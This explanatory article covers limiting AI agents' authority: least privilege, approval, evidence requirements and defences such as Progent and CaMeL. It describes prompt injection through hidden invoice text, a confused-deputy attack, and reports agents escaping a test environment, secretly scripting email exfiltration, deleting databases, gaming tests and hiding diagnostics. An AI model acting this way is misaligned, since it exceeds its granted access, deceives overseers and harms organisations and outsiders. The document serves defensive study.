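# Limiting the authority of AI systems and requiring assurance before it is granted

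## What it means to give an AI system authority

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and credentials so that it can act as well as produce text. It can search files, send messages, run code or pay a bill. To do any of this it needs access, which a person or organisation has to grant. Proposals for limiting the authority of AI systems address how much access an agent should have, whose agreement it should need before it acts, and what evidence should be required before access is granted. Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security, where researchers have worked since the 1960s on letting programs cooperate without doing damage.

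What AI agents can do has changed quickly. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, catalogued 177,436 publicly available agent tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026, and sorted them into tools for perceiving (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and acting (changing something outside the agent). Over that period, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, which the study used to measure usage. A download does not show that an agent ever called the tool, so these figures track what people install more than what agents do. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads, while financial transactions were a much smaller but fast-growing category.

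### The parts of an agent

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that leading companies define the term differently: OpenAI emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic emphasizes a model directing its own process and use of tools. For questions about authority, it is more useful to know what an agent consists of. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology says in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that an agent system consists of at least one generative AI model and software that equips the model with tools.

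The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The tools are functions it can request, such as "search this mailbox". Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that other services use to identify the agent or the person it works for. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, assembles the text the model receives, passes its requests to the tools and keeps the records. The enforcement point is software outside the model, either in the harness or beyond it, that allows or refuses each action.

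Agents vary greatly in how much of an enforcement point they have. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agents, most of them for programming, and found the same seven subsystems in each, one of which determines what runs, what waits for a person and what is forbidden. In Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program of about 100 lines, that subsystem only limits cost and the number of steps. OpenAI's Codex CLI has policy rules, a second model that reviews approvals, and a sandbox, an isolated area of the computer in which commands run. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports an outside analysis of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code in which only about 1.6% of the code was AI decision logic. The paper counts the rest as harness. Lines of code don't measure importance, but the figure does show that an agent is more than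 its model.

### How a request becomes an action

In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) jointly issued the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In one of its invented scenarios, an organisation deploys an agent to handle procurement approvals and supplier correspondence, and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contract files. Suppose a manager there tells the agent to pay a stationery supplier's September invoice.

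1. The harness sends the model the manager's message, the organisation's standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The model produces a structured request: search the mailbox for invoices from this supplier. This is still only text, and nothing has happened yet.
3. The enforcement point compares the request with its rules. May this agent, working for this manager, search this mailbox?
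4. If so, the harness runs the search, using a credential that the mail system accepts.
5. The text of the invoice goes back to the model as new input, and the model produces its next request, perhaps to compare the invoice with the purchase order.
6. Eventually the model requests a payment, with an amount and an account number. The enforcement point allows it, refuses it or holds it for a person. If it goes through, the bank moves the money.

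Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that the model "never runs anything on its own". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms. It counts a model's output as a decision once the planning software takes it up, and as an action once a tool with the authority to change something carries it out. A limit on authority has to take effect between the model's request and the running of the tool.

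An organisation could instead write "never pay more than £5,000 without asking" into the model's instructions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) says such instructions steer behaviour but don't set an enforceable boundary by themselves. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the model being probabilistic. A fixed rule in the payment software gives the same answer every time, but a probabilistic check that stops 99% of unauthorised requests still lets 1% through, and attackers can search for requests that succeed.

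The software that enforces a rule on an agent may still make the wrong decision. Christodorescu and colleagues write that a rule works only where this software can determine what an action means. When an agent operates a computer by mouse, the software receives only clicks at screen positions, which don't show whether the agent is making a payment.

### Capability, permission, authority and autonomy

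A system's capability is what it can do if nothing stops it, and its authority is what it is allowed to do. A very strong model with no tools could write a fraudulent contract amendment that would fool a lawyer, but it would have no way to send it. A twenty-line script that pays every invoice in a certain folder on Friday afternoons has almost no intelligence, yet it can empty the account. Making a model more intelligent therefore does not entitle it to more authority. Zhou and Zhang (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*: "Tool availability shows what can be invoked, while authorization governs what is allowed." *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of a research agent that can write a valid order to a stockbroker but whose limits prohibit it from placing one.

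Authority is broader than permission, which is a specific technical right such as reading a folder or issuing a payment. *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 computer security paper by Miller and Shapiro, defines permissions as the actions a program may perform on things it can reach directly, and authority as the effects it may cause either directly or through permitted dealings with other programs. In the paper's example, Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not, but Alice is allowed to talk to Bob and sends him copies of the text. Bob therefore has authority to read the file, even though he still lacks permission. Alan Karp gives a simpler example in a 2026 mailing-list discussion with Nicol and Miller. If you have permission to call a service, and the service updates a database in response, you have authority to make that update.

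An AI agent can sometimes bring about far more than its own permissions directly allow. For example, an agent might be unable to open the payroll file but administer the list of accounts that can. It could add any account to that list, including that of another agent that passes on what it reads.

Not all writers use "authority" in this way. For Zhou and Zhang, it means the resources a principal may access and the effects it may produce. In discussions of delegation, a principal is the party on whose behalf an agent acts, but Zhou and Zhang count agents as principals too. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* starts from a ceiling that the principal declares. Both describe what someone meant to allow. Miller and Shapiro describe what the arrangement in fact lets happen, which differs from what was intended whenever an organisation grants more than it realises.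 Their sense seems safer for setting limits. It makes authority everything a system is allowed to bring about, through its own permissions and through others who act on its output. If an agent could read the payroll file only by breaking the encryption, it has a worrying capability, but nobody has given it the authority to read the file.

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person deciding or checking each step. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes a graded scale for autonomy and distinguishes it from what it calls efficacy, an agent's power to affect its surroundings. According to Stein, an agent's tools determine the range of actions it can take, while its configuration determines its autonomy. For example, a procurement agent that can pay a million pounds but needs a person to approve every transfer has a great deal of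 authority and hardly any autonomy. The reverse is true of one that sorts incoming post all night unsupervised but can't send or pay anything.

### What the procurement agent might hold

"Broad access to financial systems, email and contract files" breaks down into at least six permissions.

| Permission | What it lets the agent do | Possible harm | Can the organisation undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
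| Read | Open invoices, contracts and email | Little alone; a leak if the agent can also send | Not once the information is outside |
| Draft | Prepare a message or payment for someone else to release | A wrong draft that nobody checks | Yes, until someone acts on it |
| Send | Write to suppliers in the organisation's name | False promises, disclosed prices | Rarely |
| Amend a contract | Change prices, terms or bank details | Bad obligations, misdirected payments | Sometimes, if the supplier agrees |
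| Pay | Move money | Direct loss | Only with help from the bank or the recipient |
| Grant access | Let other people or agents into these systems | Any of the above, by someone else | The access, yes; what they did with it, perhaps not |

One kind of authority can have the effect of another. If a company's accounting software pays approved suppliers automatically, an agent that can change a supplier's bank details can redirect money without having permission to make payments.

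In the scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, the organisation reviews the agent's permissions only once, at deployment, and other agents gradually come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. In the logs, these actions look like a trusted agent's ordinary work. Security specialists call this pattern a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that is tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them. The scenario is hypothetical, so it illustrates how such a loss could happen but is not evidence of how often it does.

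An attacker may not need to compromise a tool. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, which the agent then follows. A supplier's invoice might include a line in white type saying that the bank account has changed and that the agent should pay the new one. The manager can't see the line, but the model receives it as text alongside the manager's request and has no reliable way to tell who wrote which. Developers cannot make agents ignore all instructions in what they read because, as Christodorescu and colleagues explain, agents need some of them, such as a tool's documentation, which should change how an agent behaves. A useful instruction differs from an attack in where it came from and how much it changes the task. Zhou and Zhang's principle is that text can inform a decision without granting authority, so the agent may learn from an invoice how much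 is due, but the invoice cannot authorize it to pay a new account. This principle is hard to enforce because the source of an instruction is difficult to establish. Stein observes that an agent can act on a malicious instruction only if it has a tool to act with, so every permission in the table adds to what a successful injection can do.

### When authority becomes consequential

Authority is consequential when its misuse could cause large, lasting or hard-to-reverse harm, including harm to outsiders. Reversibility matters at least as much as the size of the possible loss, and people who work with agents seem to agree. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, participants cared whether an action could be undone as well as whether the rules allowed it. Stein cites incidents in which agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands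 of patient records, and he traces the damage to tools that permitted irreversible actions.

Speed can turn small permissions into large ones. With a cap of £40 per payment, software could still spend £400,000 by issuing ten thousand payments during a lunch break. An agent's mistakes can also harm people who never agreed to deal with it, such as a supplier who goes unpaid because the agent changed their bank details wrongly. Stein adds that many agents run on the same few models, so one faulty update could produce the same mistake in many organisations at once.

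Power over other people's permissions belongs on the list for a different reason. It causes no loss directly, but it can be used to obtain every other power in the table. Stein's classification puts tools for managing workspace permissions in its high-stakes group, along with tools for financial trades. His method is rough because it uses scores from a US database of occupations, which rates how much the decisions made in a job matter. It therefore grades the kind of work a tool supports, and would not distinguish a £5 refund from a £5 million transfer by the same department.

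### An adviser whose advice is always taken

Suppose the organisation removes all of the agent's permissions except reading and drafting. The agent now recommends payments and a finance officer releases them. Over a year, she releases every payment it recommends. Does the agent have authority to pay?

Judged by its permissions alone, an AI system that only makes recommendations has no authority to act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* stresses that recommending and executing differ in law and in risk, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise contrast a financial adviser that suggests trades with one that carries them out. But in their matrix, an agent with comprehensive control ranks one step from the top even if it works only through human intermediaries, level with an agent that has intermediate impact in the physical world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that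 formal authority does not fully describe practical influence, and that routine approval without real scrutiny protects little.

Miller and Shapiro's definition fits this case better than a permission list because it takes into account how the people in the chain behave. If the officer releases every payment the agent recommends, she is in Alice's position, the agent is in Bob's, and the agent has authority to pay. If she compares each recommendation with the purchase order and would stop a bad one, her checking limits what the agent can bring about. Both officers have accepted every recommendation so far, so their records can't be used to tell them apart. The difference is in what would happen to a wrong recommendation, which an organisation could test by secretly adding a few false invoices.

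An agent that can only recommend payments still has some authority over an organisation's money if the organisation has a standing process for turning its recommendations into payments. The lack of such a process distinguishes a newspaper that merely persuades readers to invest their savings by printing share tips, though the line is not sharp. Withholding permission to pay does reduce the agent's authority, because the officer who approves payments can refuse, and the delay leaves time to notice a mistake. The agent still has more authority than its permissions suggest, and nobody can tell how much more without watching the officer work.

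### Who can set the limits

Four parties can restrict an agent. The developer builds the model, and often the harness, and chooses the defaults. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, reports that Claude Code starts out read-only and asks before it edits files or runs commands, though a user can switch on automatic approval. The deployer puts the model to use and supplies its tools and credentials. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same model can have a very different profile depending on the environment and tools around it, and most of the procurement agent's authority comes from what its deployer supplies.

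The owner of a resource can refuse anything the deployer has allowed. A bank can cap transfers or require a second signature, and a supplier can decline to accept contract changes by email. Regulators can set rules for all the other parties and monitor them. Stein describes a trial with the UK's financial authorities that tracked tools for agent transactions, so that oversight would cover what agents can do as well as what models write.

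None of the four sees the whole transaction. The bank sees only an amount and an account number, so it cannot tell whether the invoice was genuine. The developer may never see the invoice. The deployer could check it, but wanted the agent in order to avoid that work.

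## The argument for tying authority to evidence

An organisation that can't check every invoice still has to decide how much its agent may do with them. Most proposals for limiting agents start from the idea that the organisation should grant little authority at first, and more only when there is evidence that the agent behaves acceptably. The argument for this has five premises.

1. The authority a system holds limits the harm it can do.
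2. Nobody can infer a system's conduct in a new setting from its capability or its average performance.
3. Developers and deployers can obtain evidence about its conduct at a tolerable cost.
4. Waiting for that evidence costs less than the losses it prevents.
5. Someone is able and willing to enforce the limit.

People who disagree about AI agents often disagree about only one or two of these. For example, someone may accept that an agent's behavior is hard to predict and still think the drawbacks of waiting are too great.

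### Premise 1: authority limits harm

An agent that can only read invoices shouldn't be able to empty a bank account, however bad its judgement. The objection is that a capable agent may get around its limits and do harm that nobody authorized. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent can also persuade people to do what it isn't permitted to do itself. A procurement agent with no permission to pay can still write to the finance officer that a supplier will stop deliveries tonight unless she releases £30,000.

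In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) add that some agents are harder to contain than others. They rank agents on five levels by how much control the model has over what the program does. At the four lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from communicating with third parties. At the top level, the agent writes and runs new code and can create security breaches its developers did not foresee.

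Proponents reply that a limit is still useful even if an agent can sometimes get around it. An agent with no payment permission has to find a flaw or fool a person before it can move money, and either attempt may fail or leave traces. People can also correct the causes of these failures. In the OpenAI case, according to an article in The National Interest (2026), people turned down the models' safety limits for the test, designed the sealed environment, and gave the agents a tool that could reach the internet. On this account, the incident shows that one set of limits was badly built.

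But the reply works only for limits that someone has tried to break. It also makes capability matter again, because a stronger model will find more of the flaws. A boundary that contained last year's agent may not contain its replacement.

### Premise 2: capability does not predict conduct

The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) describes AI capability as "jagged", with strong results on some tasks and significant failures on others. It also notes that there is often a gap between what systems do in tests and how reliably they perform in real conditions. In February 2026, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, announced a paper on measuring what they call the capability-reliability gap.

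An average can hide the failures that matter most. If one invoice in a thousand includes a change of bank details, an agent could get every one of those wrong and still handle 99.9% of invoices correctly.

Instructions don't close the gap either, because they are always incomplete. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, the security writer Bruce Schneier compares people who give tasks to agents with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and could not list all the restrictions on his wish in advance. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, gives an example from the kind of work done at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Someone asks an agent to fix a physics simulation that keeps failing. The agent could get the run to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or by dropping the diagnostic that reports the problem. Either step would complete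 the task but hide evidence that the scientists needed. A procurement agent told to clear a backlog of unmatched invoices could take similar shortcuts.

Even training meant to make a model safer might have unexpected effects. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in November that one of its agents, after a reset of its context (the text it was working from), had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training the model to resist prompt injection. A single incident with an uncertain cause doesn't show how common such side effects are, but nobody would have predicted this one from the model's scores.

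### The comparison with trusted employees

A good objection to this argument is that it holds software to a higher standard than people. A company may hire a finance clerk after an interview and two references, and let her make payments within a month, without asking for her error rate. People are inconsistent too, and DeBardeleben accepts that they "fail constantly" and that many AI systems will do better than many humans on many tasks.

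The usual reply is that the company relies on deterrence as well as its evidence about the clerk. She knows that if she steals, she may lose her job, her professional standing and possibly her freedom. DeBardeleben calls the lack of such consequences for software "accountability asymmetry". Engineers can retrain a model or shut it down after a bad payment, but the model had no career at stake when it requested the payment, and the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it.

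*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes which of an employer's safeguards carry over to AI agents. Separation of duties can become a rule requiring a second party's approval, and supervision can become a human sign-off, but professional duty has no equivalent. An employee who is able and formally permitted to do something may still refrain because the circumstances are odd and she thinks her manager should see it first. An organisation can't assume that an agent will hold back in the same way.

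This reply is stronger for misconduct than for mistakes. Fear of dismissal deters theft and probably makes people more careful, but it doesn't stop a tired clerk from misreading a digit. When an agent's failures are mistakes like this, it seems fair to compare its error rate directly with people's. But software works faster than people, so a faulty agent can do more damage before anyone stops it.

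DeBardeleben thinks the law can supply part of the missing restraint by holding the company liable, much as we hold the manufacturer and the airline responsible for an autopilot rather than trying to punish the autopilot. Liability gives a company reason to take care when it decides what an agent may do, but it affects the agent only through those decisions. He distinguishes the question of who pays after a failure from the question of "what keeps this action from going through under uncertainty". A company that fears a lawsuit still needs a payment limit, or something like it, to make the system safer.

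He also doesn't recommend giving agents something to lose, because an agent trained to protect its own continued operation might resist shutdown or conceal its errors, which would make it harder to govern. He concludes that the more a system can change, and the harder its changes are to undo, the stronger the case for trusting it has to be. For an assistant that only summarises logs, the difference from a human may not matter.

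### Premise 3: evidence at a tolerable cost

Tests can be gamed. A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and a developer may publish only flattering results. At a Harvard panel reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Who's in charge here?* (2026), Avijit Ghosh, one of Mitchell's co-authors, described an era of "benchmark maxing", in which companies try to win public trust by posting more supposed benchmarks than they need. Jeff Dunn of the Digital Trust Council said an evaluation is "just a marketing stunt" if nobody has validated or audited it.

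Ghosh still saw value in evaluation. He argued that tests should measure both how a system behaves and how it affects people, and pointed to decades of research on how humans interact with computers. He also warned against restricting evaluation to about 20 approved organisations, because members of the public may notice problems that experts miss. Under his proposal, anyone could report a problem, and a government might free a company from liability for it if the company fixed it within 60 days.

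The obvious defence for a deployer is to run its own trial. A vendor can prepare a model for a published benchmark far more easily than for one company's invoices from last March, with a few forgeries mixed in. The model may still recognise that it is being tested, so the evidence will be imperfect. How much that matters depends on how much evidence the decision requires, which varies enormously, as a simple calculation shows.

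### A break-even sum

The figures here are invented for illustration. An agent saves $5 of staff time on each invoice, and a wrong payment loses $40,000. If a share *p* of payments goes wrong, the average loss per payment is *p* × $40,000. The agent saves more than it loses only if

*p* < 5 / 40,000 = 1 in 8,000.

Now suppose the bank refuses any payment from the agent above $2,000. A wrong payment can lose at most $2,000, and the condition becomes

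*p* < 5 / 2,000 = 1 in 400.

Lowering an agent's payment limit from $40,000 to $2,000 doesn't change the model, but the organisation can tolerate an error rate twenty times higher, and needs only about a twentieth as many error-free trials to show that the agent meets it. Narrower authority therefore needs less evidence, and an organisation that can't run enough trials to show that an agent is safe enough for $40,000 payments may well be able to do so for $2,000 ones.

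If many genuine invoices exceed the $2,000 cap, people will have to handle them and the $5 saving will disappear. Small payments add up, so the bank should also limit the daily total.

The sum leaves out the mistakes of the clerk whom the agent replaces. If she also makes a wrong $40,000 payment once in 10,000 invoices, only the agent's additional errors count against it, and without the cap the threshold relaxes from 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 4,400. But the sum also leaves out losses outside the organisation, such as those of unpaid suppliers, so a threshold that suits the deployer can be too lax for everyone else.

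Average error rates are also a poor guide when errors cluster. A rate of 1 in 400 might mean one bad payment every week or two, or none for a year and then thirty in one morning, all from a single forged template that the agent failed to detect.

### Premise 4: waiting costs less than it saves

The same invented organisation can work out what a delay costs. Suppose it receives 1,000 invoices a month, nearly all of them small, and is considering a three-month trial in which the agent drafts payments but staff do the work as before. The trial would forgo a $5 saving on each of 3,000 invoices, or $15,000 in total. If the agent's true error rate is 1 in 2,000, letting it pay from the first day would produce an average of 1.5 wrong payments over the same period. Without a cap, the expected loss from those payments is $60,000, and the trial is clearly worth it. With the $2,000 cap, the expected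 loss is $3,000, so the trial would cost five times as much as the losses it prevents.

So the premise is true of broad authority and can be false of narrow authority. The organisation would run a trial because it doesn't know the error rate when it decides. Not knowing matters less with the cap, since the organisation benefits overall at any error rate below 1 in 400.

Delay can also weaken defenses against attack. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that the United States must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries accelerate their offensive ones. The same concern applies to a hospital whose security team waits for evidence about its agent while criminals are already using theirs. This is a serious reason to move quickly, but it supports some grants of authority much better than others. Letting the agent search the hospital's logs and propose repairs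 provides much of the defensive value at little risk, but if it can change every machine on the network unsupervised, so can an attacker who hijacks it.

In some settings, a person can't check each action. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, observes that a driverless taxi has to avoid an accident in a split second, without consulting anyone, and that a passenger can't specify every turn of the wheel. Such a vehicle is meant to have considerable autonomy. The example is a reason not to require human approval everywhere, but prior evidence matters more in such cases because nobody will be there to catch a mistake.

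If two firms sell the same service and one skips the trial, that firm may take the other's customers before it suffers its first large loss. The careful firm can't solve this problem alone, because it needs either customers who can tell which firm is more careful or a rule that binds both firms.

### Premise 5: someone will enforce the limit

The parties best placed to enforce a limit often profit from loosening it. The deployer wants the savings, and the developer wants customers to use its product for more tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), admit that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions".

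Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, says in the Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* (2026) that behaviour like that in the July incident is evidence about the developer's safety case (its structured argument that the system is safe enough), its testing and its release decisions. She wants duties to test and to report incidents, liability for foreseeable harm, and enforceable criteria that a company must meet before it releases autonomous capabilities. Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents* proposes a US federal register where companies would list, before release, any agent that can handle money, control devices or run code. The register would record what the agent can do, where it may operate and how the company tested it, and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA could quickly suspend the agent.

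These are proposals, and a suspension power helps only if the agency notices the problem. The best reply to the objection is that no single party has to enforce everything. A bank can enforce a $2,000 cap without seeing the invoices, and it has its own reasons to prevent fraud. Simple limits on amounts, recipients and tools need less evidence to justify, and it is easier to find someone to enforce them.

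This remains the weakest of the five premises. It is plausible for payments, where an independent institution already stands between the agent and the money. It is much less plausible for a developer using its own model on its own computers, or for a rival in a country whose government declines to act.

### Where the main positions differ

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems able to write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They sorted claims about agents from research papers, product marketing and news reports by the values at stake, such as privacy, safety and accuracy, and judged how greater autonomy affects each value. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and they favor semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. They also cite a 1980 incident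 in which computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. They argue that artificial general intelligence should not have full autonomy either, in response to those who hope it will solve problems such as hunger.

In terms of the five premises, they doubt that any evidence could justify the top level. Their review is a reasoned judgement about risks and does not measure how often harm occurs. It is also unclear where they draw the line. Their table of levels puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top, which would include a programming assistant confined to a sandbox, but their definition seems to exclude such an assistant. A procurement agent that runs no code could sit a level lower and still drain the account, a danger they raise for agents connected to a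 bank. Limiting what an agent can reach deals with that case more directly than limiting its autonomy.

Mitchell said in a February 2026 interview with The Indian Express, *‘Ethics precedes regulation’*, that regulation tends to lag AI development and that ethicists can help companies weigh benefits against harms in the meantime.

Narayanan and Kapoor had more confidence in ordinary engineering. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they described AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic policy or technical breakthroughs. Their proposed controls included auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and least privilege. In their September 2025 guide to the essay, they warned against "the false comfort of prediction" and favoured resilience, the ability to adapt to harms that nobody foresaw. Their argument puts more weight on the first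 premise than on the third, because it relies more on limiting the damage a system can do than on forecasting what it will do.

In their 2026 essay, they still emphasize controls but are less confident. They argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that controlling agents is not a solved problem and will become harder as agents improve. They now call for research on better controls, tools that make existing methods usable, and changes inside companies so that staff adopt them. They also want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. This brings them considerably closer to the view that the fifth premise won't come true by itself.

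The America First Policy Institute, a US think tank that wants the government to adopt agents faster, recommends strong security standards, clear guidance on deployment and public investment in reliability research. It says many institutions hold back because of legitimate security concerns, including agents' unpredictable behaviour and the risk of hijacking, and argues that these measures would speed up adoption. Some other advocates of fast adoption resist anything that slows deployment. The institute does not measure the effect it predicts, but its argument is at least consistent with the break-even sum. The finance director who refuses to give an agent access to the bank account may agree once someone shows her a cap and a few hundred clean trials.

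## Least privilege: only the access a task needs

A payment cap applies a much older rule, which security engineers call least privilege. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage, because a program that fails or is taken over by an attacker can do harm only with the access it has.

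Organisations followed the rule badly long before they had agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, which found that accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, which found that 99.8% had more access than they needed. Excess permissions persist because most holders never use them. An accountant who could open the payroll file but never does causes no trouble. Leaving spare permissions with an agent is riskier, because an injected instruction can make the agent use them.

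### Why the rule is harder to apply to agents

Granting only the access a task needs requires knowing what the task involves. A programmer who writes a script to pay Friday's invoices knows which folder it reads and which account it pays from. A manager who tells an agent to "sort out the overdue stationery bills" has given it only a goal, and the agent chooses the steps as it goes. It may find halfway through that an invoice is in a colleague's mailbox, or that a credit note in the contracts folder reduces the amount due.

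Zhou and Zhang point out that different ways of reaching the same goal can need different permissions. If the invoice is a scanned image, the agent could read it with software on the company's own machines or upload it to an online service that turns images into text. Uploading it discloses the invoice to another company, so the agent would need more than permission to read it.

Often nobody writes a policy, because the developer doesn't know the customer's suppliers and the manager just wants the bill paid. The agent then runs with the default settings. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited software frameworks for building agents and found that common defaults let an agent use any tool made available to it without separate authorization, even when the tool sends payments.

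The elastic least privilege paper gives an example. A programmer connects a coding assistant to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository (project folder) the programmer can access. The assistant needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. Security researchers have shown that a malicious message in a public repository could steer such an assistant into publishing private code. A token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented this, but it would also have stopped the assistant from doing the programmer's next task, repairing some code.

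### Five levels at which to narrow access

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five levels at which an organisation can apply least privilege. For a procurement agent that has to pay one stationery invoice, the levels might look like this.

| Level | What the organisation decides | Setting for this invoice |
|---|---|---|
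| Tools visible | Which tools the model can request | Mail search, purchase-order lookup and payment, but no contract editor |
| Each call | Whether a request may run now | One payment, and only after the agent has found a matching purchase order |
| Arguments | Which values the request may contain | The account in the supplier register, and at most the amount ordered |
| Data returned | How much of the result the model receives | This invoice and order, without other suppliers' prices |
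| Rights passed on | What the agent may hand to others | A second agent may read this invoice and nothing else |

Hiding tools is the easiest of these to set up, but this agent needs the payment tool, so hiding the others won't stop it from paying a forged account number. The setting on arguments matters most here.

Many existing services can't express such a setting. Agents commonly connect to them through OAuth, a standard that lets one program use a person's account on another service without learning the password. The service issues a token with a "scope", such as permission to send payments. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope covers a type of operation and can't represent the particular operation a task calls for, such as paying one supplier £312 for September. The organisation needs additional software to enforce a limit that specific.

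### Progent: checking each call against rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. It would handle the stationery invoice as follows.

1. The manager asks the agent to pay the September invoice. A language model turns the request into a first rule, which allows a search for mail from this supplier. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.
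2. The search returns the invoice. The policy-writing model now proposes further rules, allowing the agent to look up the purchase order and pay £312 to the supplier's registered account.
3. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, works out whether the new rules would allow anything that the old ones didn't. If not, they take effect at once. These do, so they wait for approval.
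4. Hidden text in the invoice gives a different account number. Suppose it fools the policy-writing model, which proposes a rule allowing payment to that account. The solver recognises this as an expansion too, and it also waits.
5. The agent requests a payment. Progent checks the tool's name and the arguments against the approved rules, then either lets the call through or returns an error, so that the agent can try something else.

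The set of calls the agent may make can therefore shrink automatically but can't grow without approval. The organisation decides whether approval comes from a person, from fixed rules or automatically.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, in which attackers plant instructions in the text that tools return. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. A simpler defence, which removed unneeded tools before the agent started, stopped fewer attacks and left the agent completing fewer legitimate tasks, because it could only allow or block a whole tool.

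In these tests the approver accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user. This made the test demanding, but it also meant that the solver's check in steps 3 and 4 blocked nothing. The improvement came from the policy-writing model's judgement about what each task needed and from refusing everything else. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

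The size of the improvement also depends on how easily the model is fooled. Both main tests used GPT-4o, an old model by now. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a trial of AgentDojo's banking tasks with two 2026 models, in which none of the attacks succeeded even without a defence. The trial used one kind of attack and only 20 pairs of task and attack per condition, so it doesn't show that newer models are safe. But a benchmark can't show how much a defence helps if the attacks already fail without it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, as if the attacker had taken over the model completely. That seems a better test of an external limit, which should hold however the model behaves.

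### CaMeL: planning before reading

In Progent, hidden text can reach both the agent and the model that writes its rules. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues designed CaMeL (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) so the model that plans the work never reads the invoice. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on this design, describes CaMeL's parts.

The planning model sees only the manager's request. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, finds the purchase order, and pays if the invoice and purchase order agree. A second model reads the invoice and extracts the values, but it has no tools and can't send instructions back to the planner. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. When the program reaches the payment, a policy checks those records. For instance, it could refuse any account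 number that came from an email and require one from the supplier register.

Hidden text in the invoice could still make the second model extract the wrong account number, but the policy would reject that number because of its source, and the text couldn't add a step to the plan. It could, however, influence which of the planned steps the program takes, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls branch steering. If the program pays whenever the invoice matches the purchase order, a forger who knows the amount ordered can trigger a payment with a fake invoice. The manager's request allowed for that payment, so CaMeL's separation of instructions from data has not failed, even though the company has paid and received nothing in return.

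Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The guarantee covers the flow of instructions and data that the policies govern, so its usefulness depends on how good those policies are. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), CaMeL also needs a special interpreter, and its planner can't define its own functions in the programs it writes.

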